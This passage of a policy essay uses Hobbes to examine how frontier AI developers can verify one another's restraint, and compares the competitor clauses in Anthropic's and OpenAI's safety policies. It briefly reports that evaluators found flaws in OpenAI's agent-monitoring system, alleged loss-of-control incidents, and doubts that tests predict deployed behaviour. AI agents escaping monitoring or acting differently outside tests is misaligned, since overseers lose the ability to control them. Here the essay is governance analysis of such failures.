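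Anthropic has largely done what it promised in September, at least for one evaluator, and OpenAI has so far done less than it promised. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment early in 2027. The shortfall will have been a delay if the later phases bring the access Altman described, but otherwise it will be a sign that OpenAI is unwilling to keep such a promise once it becomes inconvenient.

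### Willing but unable

A developer might sincerely promise to keep a new model out of its research for two weeks and later find that its agents had used the model anyway. In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a covenant still binds if the thing promised turns out to be impossible. The person who made it owes something of equal value or, if that is impossible too, "the unfeigned endeavour of performing as much as is possible".

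The non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to try out embedded evaluation. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI said it had since repaired the ones affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs. California has also sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, though no court has yet tested the allegation.

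A company that is unable to control its models may be as dangerous to a rival as one that is unwilling to, but the sensible response is different. The rival might help repair a faulty monitoring system by sharing a better one, but not by threatening to race. Hobbes's rule concerns signs "of the will not to perform". An honest failure is not such a sign unless the company knows about the weakness and does not try to repair it.

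Evaluators also have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to know whether test results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

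### What outsiders can check

How much a developer can learn about a rival depends on what it wants to know and whether anyone independent is inside the rival's offices.

| Question about a rival | From outside | With an evaluator inside |
|---|---|---|
| Is it building a very large data centre? | Usually | Yes |
| Is it carrying out a long training run there? | Only roughly | Yes, from records of how it uses its chips |
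| Is it using an unreleased model for its own research? | Hardly at all | Yes, if the evaluator can see internal systems |
| Has it found a more efficient way to train? | Hardly at all | Only if the evaluator can see its research |

A large data centre uses a lot of land and electricity, and satellites can photograph it. A long training run needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, but from outside it may look much like a data centre answering customers' questions. An idea for a better training method can fit into a short file. Such a method may also make it less useful to monitor data centres and training runs, because a company that has it can train an equally capable model with fewer chips.

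How well developers can observe one another matters when they decide what to limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing in terms of when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. A capability limit targets the danger directly, but nobody outside a company can see how capable its unreleased models are. A limit on computing power is easier to check, but developers can more easily get around it by using better methods.

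OpenAI has proposed that developers publish a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories calculate it differently, so a rival could not easily compare the figures. Even comparable figures might do harm. Roussel and colleagues cite earlier work on AI races which found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a catastrophe more likely, because competitors then skimp on safety. An inspector might therefore do better to confirm that Birch has kept to a limit without telling Alder how good Birch's model is.

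According to Business Standard, Musk has suggested that competitors examine one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would give the job to an industry-wide body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Competitors have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them and to copy what they see, so an independent body is more suitable. Neither proposal would reveal much about a model that a company never intended to release.

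Checks on written reports are weaker. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values developers' published risk reports and says they often contain embarrassing admissions. But he doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game.

An agreement between countries would be even harder to verify. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026) notes that developers can train models using facilities and supplies that are difficult to monitor internationally. The countries would also have to agree on which development triggers a slowdown, who certifies compliance and when the limits end.

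### What an inspector's mistakes would do

Inspectors will sometimes miss a breach or report one that did not happen. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Birch is carrying out a forbidden training run. An inspector would detect such a run 80 per cent of the time, and would report one 5 per cent of the time when there was none. After a clean report, Alder should lower its estimate to about 2 per cent. After an accusation, it should raise it to 64 per cent, which still leaves a 36 per cent chance that Birch is innocent.

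Now suppose Alder worries that Birch is secretly working on a better training method, which the inspector would notice only 10 per cent of the time. A clean report lowers Alder's estimate of the chance that Birch is doing so from 10 per cent to 9.5. Alder would be wrong to rely on this report as much as on the other.

The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of reports. Suppose four honest companies each receive a report every month for six months, and each report has an independent 5 per cent chance of being a false accusation. The chance that at least one company is falsely accused is then 71 per cent, so a pact that ended at the first accusation would probably collapse even if everybody kept it. If the companies acted only when a second inspector independently agreed, the chance of a false alarm over the six months would fall to about 6 per cent, but the share of real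 breaches caught would also fall, from 80 per cent to 64. These error rates are invented, and a real agreement would have to measure them, for instance by asking a company to stage a breach without warning the inspectors.

### Inspection without a common power

An inspector can report that Birch is cheating but cannot make it stop, so inspection is not a common power in Hobbes's sense. Inspection may still remove much of the reason for wanting a common power, because a developer that would hold back if its rivals did the same needs to know what they are doing more than it needs the power to punish them.

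Inspection also reduces the harm from trusting the wrong company. If a forbidden run takes four months and Alder learns about it after one, Alder can resume training before Birch finishes. In the earlier example, where Alder valued being overtaken at −10, it could tolerate a 20 per cent chance that Birch would race. If early warning raised that value to −1, Alder could tolerate a 50 per cent chance, even though Birch would be no more honest.

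Inspection works only if Alder has time to respond, which it would not have if Birch could gain a decisive lead in a few days. It also helps less against a company that prefers to race whatever its rivals do. Such a company will cheat openly if nobody can punish it, so Alder would need a law that could stop it.

At present a developer can also dismiss its evaluators whenever it likes, though doing so would at least be visible. If Birch had agreed to a pause with inspections and then locked the inspectors out, Alder would have a new cause of fear, and a much stronger one than a rumour.

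Without an agreement, Birch's refusal of an inspection proves less, since Birch may be protecting its secrets or may distrust the particular inspector. Alder should consider what Birch offers in place of the inspection. If Birch rejects every inspector and every kind of record, even of how much computing power it uses, Alder has a good reason not to sign an agreement with it.

Refusing inspection gives stronger grounds for suspicion when a company has promised to accept it, or has called for it in public while resisting it in private. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accuses OpenAI of the latter. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI may have objected to the details of those proposals. It could answer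 the suspicion by publishing the wording of an audit requirement it would support, and by letting METR check whether it keeps its own commitments.

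## How published safety policies make restraint depend on rivals

An evaluator can report what Birch is doing now, but Alder also wants to know what Birch will do if another company releases a dangerous model or cuts its safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an answer to this kind of question in a competitor clause, a passage in a developer's safety policy that makes its restraint depend on rivals' conduct. The two companies treat doubt about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI keeps its safeguards until it can confirm that a rival has acted dangerously, while Anthropic promises to delay a model only when it has good evidence that no careless rival is close to it.

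### Who could complain of a breach

Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) a "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks. No rival signed it or promised anything in return, so for Hobbes it is a bare promise about the future, which transfers no right to anyone.

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a breach of covenant injures only the person to whom the covenant was made, even if somebody else bears the damage. If a master tells his servant to give money to a stranger and the servant does not, the stranger bears the loss, but the servant has wronged only the master, whom he covenanted to obey. If Anthropic ignored its safety policy and released a dangerous model, its rivals and the public might suffer the damage, but Anthropic would have done them no injustice in Hobbes's sense, because it made no covenant with them.

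Some of Anthropic's employees might have a better claim. Amodei says many people joined the company because it was known for some responsible practice. An engineer has a covenant if she accepted a lower salary in exchange for Anthropic's promise to pause in certain conditions, but not if she only read the policy and liked it.

A company's promise to itself also does not bind it. Hobbes says in chapter 26 that "he that can bind, can release", so someone who is bound only to himself is not bound. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can propose a change to it. The board approves the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so a rival that relied on the old one might get no warning.

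California can enforce some promises of this kind under SB 53. But Anthropic deals with that law in a separate document, and thezvi complains that the company wrote one framework for the law and another "for real". OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how it meets Californian and European requirements, while keeping its older safety policy as the foundation. The promises that matter most to a rival may therefore be in documents the state cannot enforce.

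Anthropic's competitor clause describes what the company will do in certain circumstances, but it is not a covenant with rivals. It looks more like one than other parts of the policy do, because it seems to mean "we will if you will", and Anthropic hopes that such commitments will help to avoid a race to the bottom. The two companies would have a covenant if OpenAI offered to tighten its safeguards in return for Anthropic's keeping to the clause, and Anthropic accepted. Whichever of them performed first would then have a claim on the other.

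### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it plans to keep its current protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that every frontier developer also be able to make a strong argument that its systems will not cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow its recommendations unilaterally. Appendix A describes three scenarios in which the company makes narrower promises.

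In one scenario, Anthropic is in the lead because it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop another. Anthropic promises to then delay development and deployment for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But the promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

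The delay uses up the lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and thought a lead of less than two months was insignificant, it could stop waiting after about four months, even if its safety argument needed five. Its rivals could shorten the wait by working faster.

In another scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk, and will delay its own models until it does.

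The condition is hard to meet because it covers all these competitors. Suppose there are four of them, and Anthropic wants to be 90 per cent sure that none is careless. If their conduct is independent, Anthropic must be about 97 per cent sure about each one. A single company could prevent the promise from ever applying by publishing nothing about its safety work.

In the remaining scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt it at no greater cost than the competitor did. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not promise to delay a model while it does so.

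These scenarios leave out the one developers fear most, in which a careless rival is close behind or ahead. Appendix A doesn't require a delay in that case. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so. That freedom gives rivals less assurance than a promise to pause would.

Anthropic does make it harder for itself to go ahead in that case. If it justifies a decision partly by the risks that other companies' models already pose, it must describe in a public Risk Report how its safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a high absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies'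 models.

The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. By this Anthropic means that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has at least doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This does not show that the company has reached its threshold. If progress would have slowed by half without AI, and AI's help brought it back to its usual speed, the models would be improving twice as fast as they otherwise would, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold because the overall pace had not risen.

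### The pause commitment that Anthropic replaced

Anthropic's earlier promise was simpler. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless the company had safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which introduced Risk Reports and separated the company's own plans from its advice to the industry.

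Anthropic now says that its old policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which makes the policy sound firmer than it was. In the first version, of September 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the danger. It would then acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the American government to regulate.

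So Anthropic's policy has always included an exception, which at first required a rogue state and an emergency, and later required dangerous conduct by another developer. Under both versions, Anthropic had to wait for safeguards unless the exception applied. The present policy requires it to delay a highly capable model only if it can establish something favourable about its rivals.

Anthropic says it makes its restraint depend on rivals because of a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice may produce a bad result for all of them. The total risk depends on several developers. If a careful developer stopped while the others continued, Anthropic argues, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says "this situation has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

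If the old commitment had been a covenant with rivals, this would not have justified withdrawing from it. Hobbes requires a new fact or sign to justify withdrawal, and Anthropic already knew in 2023 that a competitor might be careless. Since the commitment was a bare promise, Anthropic could change its mind without wronging its rivals. But a company sincerely trying to keep the old promise could have waited for the situation to arise, because its policy already made an exception for it.

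Anthropic might answer that if it had waited and suspended its promise in the middle of a race, others would have suspected it of inventing an excuse, whereas in February it could explain the change calmly and in advance. This is a good reason to announce the conditions early, but it does not explain why Anthropic should be free to go ahead when it does not know whether its rivals are careful.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

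Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls an ability High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could cause severe harm in a new way. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until the model has sufficient safeguards, and requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

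Its competitor clause concerns a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires for the same kind of ability, on four conditions:

1. It judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
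3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.
4. It shares information to support that claim.

Suppose Elm releases a model that can carry out cyberattacks and lets anyone use it without supervision. Birch has a similar model, but it checks every customer's identity before giving them access and monitors what they do. Under a clause like OpenAI's, Birch might admit more people if it kept monitoring them. It could not give up both precautions, because it would then be no more careful than Elm.

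Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. They are right that the clause covers Critical systems, but OpenAI would still have to meet all four conditions.

The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than a rival's stops companies with such clauses from undercutting one another. If Elm's safeguards score 40 on some agreed scale, Birch may go down to 45, and Alder could use Elm's release to justify 45 too, but neither could go below 40. However, the least careful company still sets the limit for everyone. If Elm then cuts its score to 20, Birch and Alder may both be able to lower theirs further, provided they can still show that they are not adding meaningfully to the overall risk, which becomes easier to show as the world becomes more dangerous.

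Rivals' conduct also affects OpenAI's ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, has to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, using public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not apply the four conditions to this judgement. If the group concluded that a new model needed fewer safeguards because rivals had already made the same ability widely available, OpenAI might not count that as an adjustment it had to announce. OpenAI could remove this doubt by applying the conditions whenever a rival's conduct affected the group's recommendation.

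OpenAI may have changed these rules since. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing costs. On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached that level. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

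It is unclear whether the rewritten rules keep the competitor clause. This matters more now that safeguards use so much computing power, because a rival that skipped the monitoring would save a good deal of it, and OpenAI would have more to gain from doing the same.

### Who has to prove what

The clauses differ on five points.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | It must delay if it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safety arguments | It may lower safeguards if a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable ones |
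| Judge | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and the Trust if rivals' risks play a major role | Company leaders, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice and under a board committee's oversight |
| Evidence | Clear or strong evidence before the promise applies | Rigorous confirmation before the exception applies |
| Extent of release | No promise to delay outside the scenarios, though its own safety plans continue | Partial, and only for the kind of ability concerned |
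| Announcement | An explanation in a Risk Report, every three to six months | Public acknowledgement of the change |

Each company judges its rivals for itself, as people do in Hobbes's state of nature. The companies' policies differ most when the evidence about a rival is inconclusive. Suppose Alder has a clause like Anthropic's and Birch has one like OpenAI's, and both treat a claim as established only when they are at least 90 per cent sure of it. Cedar is the only other developer close to them. Alder must delay only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that Cedar is careful. Birch may lower its safeguards only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that Cedar is careless. If both put the chance that Cedar is careless anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent, Birch must keep its safeguards but Alder does not have to delay.

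The threshold formula shows what each company would have to believe for its clause to make sense. A company that stops holding back at a 10 per cent suspicion must think racing would save it nine times as much if Cedar was careless as it would waste if Cedar was careful. A company that holds back until its suspicion reaches 90 per cent must think the waste would be nine times the saving. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published such figures, and their clauses are not exactly comparable because Anthropic's is about delaying models while OpenAI's is about the level of safeguards.

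Anthropic's clause resembles Hobbes's rule that the laws of nature require peaceable action only from people who have sufficient security. The company wants a better world than it thinks it can safely create alone, and will act when it has assurance. But if it insists on strong evidence about every competitor, it asks for more assurance than Hobbes does. He does not require certainty, and he would not excuse someone whom a careless rival could not endanger. The scenario in which Anthropic leads also fits his rule, because the company is then secure through its own strength and does not need to trust anyone.

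OpenAI's clause is closer to Hobbes's rule about covenants, which hold until a new cause of fear appears. OpenAI is stricter with itself than Hobbes would be, because it requires confirmation and gives up only some of its safeguards, whereas he lets a reasonable suspicion void a covenant altogether. But OpenAI has made no covenant, so it could repeal the clause at any time.

Google DeepMind's policy was further from either rule. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every developer uses them, and that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar measures. It did not say in that passage how many others it meant or how it would find out. A rival could not tell from this whether Google DeepMind would hold back in a doubtful case, or what evidence to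 send it.

### Whether a conditional promise is better than one that fails

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, gives the change a qualified defence in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it will not follow in practice. It also values the Risk Reports, but notes that they still depend largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

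A false promise can do more harm than no promise. If Alder delays its own model because Birch promised to pause, Alder may lose its lead if Birch doesn't pause. If Birch had said it would pause only under certain conditions, Alder could have planned for that.

This defence assumes that Anthropic would have broken the old promise. Anthropic (2026) lists some early lapses in the company's compliance, which it disclosed in 2024. In one case the company finished its evaluations three days late, and it then extended the permitted interval from three months to six. But it attributed the delay to improving the tests, and none of the listed lapses involved pressure from a rival. The lapses show that detailed rules are hard to follow exactly, but they do not show that a company would abandon a pause when a competitor overtook it.

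GovAI worries that other companies may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting anything comparable to Anthropic's reports. If they did, Anthropic's prediction about the industry would be partly self-fulfilling. Anthropic would have more reason to think its rivals careless, and so would be less likely to have to delay.

A more basic criticism is that making restraint conditional on rivals may hide other reasons for going ahead. Amodei says that stopping AI development would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns rivals. Thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. If he would not, better assurance about rivals might persuade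 Anthropic to slow down but not to stop.

A company can want a slower race without wanting to end it, so that answer would not make the competitor clause insincere. But rivals would learn from it how much restraint they could obtain by being careful themselves. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He does not make this conditional on what rivals do, although Appendix A allows the company to resume once its lead disappears. The two statements are compatible only if Anthropic could lack a convincing safety argument for a particular model while believing that safe AI is possible. Thezvi doubts that Amodei would recognise when he ought to stop.

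Similarly, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same. It also says that OpenAI accepted a real competitive disadvantage by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic did not wait for its rivals before its delay in November either. Both companies have therefore shown more restraint than their competitor clauses required, which weakens the claim that they can never risk acting first.

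Tegmark's charge that developers spent years stalling regulation also applies to competitor clauses. Anthropic can partly answer it, because whenever it relies on rivals' risks to justify going ahead, it must report what it has done to encourage regulation, and readers can compare that report with its lobbying. OpenAI's clause has no such condition, and adding one would be a small burden if OpenAI wants the rules it has called for.

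### What rivals can conclude from a competitor clause

Thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warns against relying on the framework's own list of changes, which he found incomplete. Alder should therefore read the whole of a rival's policy before signing a pause, since it could not later cite a clause it already knew about as a new cause of fear. But if Birch widened its exception after signing, say in the second month of a six-month pause, Alder would have new evidence about Birch's intentions and could ask for an explanation.

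Without a pact, a competitor clause can reassure rivals or alarm them, depending on who else has one. Suppose Alder and Birch are the only two developers near the frontier, and both have clauses like Anthropic's. Each thinks the other is as likely to be careless as careful. Neither has the strong evidence that would oblige it to delay, so both may go ahead, although each would have waited if it had been sure the other was careful.

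If both had clauses like OpenAI's, both would keep their safeguards, because neither could confirm that the other had done anything wrong. If only Birch had such a clause, its continued restraint would gradually give Alder the evidence that Alder's own clause requires. Either at least one company has to hold back while it is still in doubt, or the two have to agree on a date when both will start.

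Anthropic's own policy offers a way out of this difficulty, because the company says there that it intends to invest in "legible demonstrations" of its safety work, meaning ones that outsiders can understand and check. If METR's staff can confirm what Anthropic is doing, rivals with similar clauses will have less reason to say that they lack evidence. The demonstrations would be more useful if Anthropic also said what evidence it would accept from others, such as a report by evaluators with equivalent access. At present, even if a rival opened its records to METR, Anthropic could still say that the evidence was not strong enough.

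OpenAI's clause has a different gap, in that it contains no promise to restore safeguards once the careless rival improves. On Hobbes's terms, a company that lowered its safeguards because of Elm should restore them once Elm raised its own. OpenAI could promise to review any reduction every month and reverse it within a fixed time after the rival adopts comparable safeguards. Elm would then know that if it became more careful, its competitors would too.
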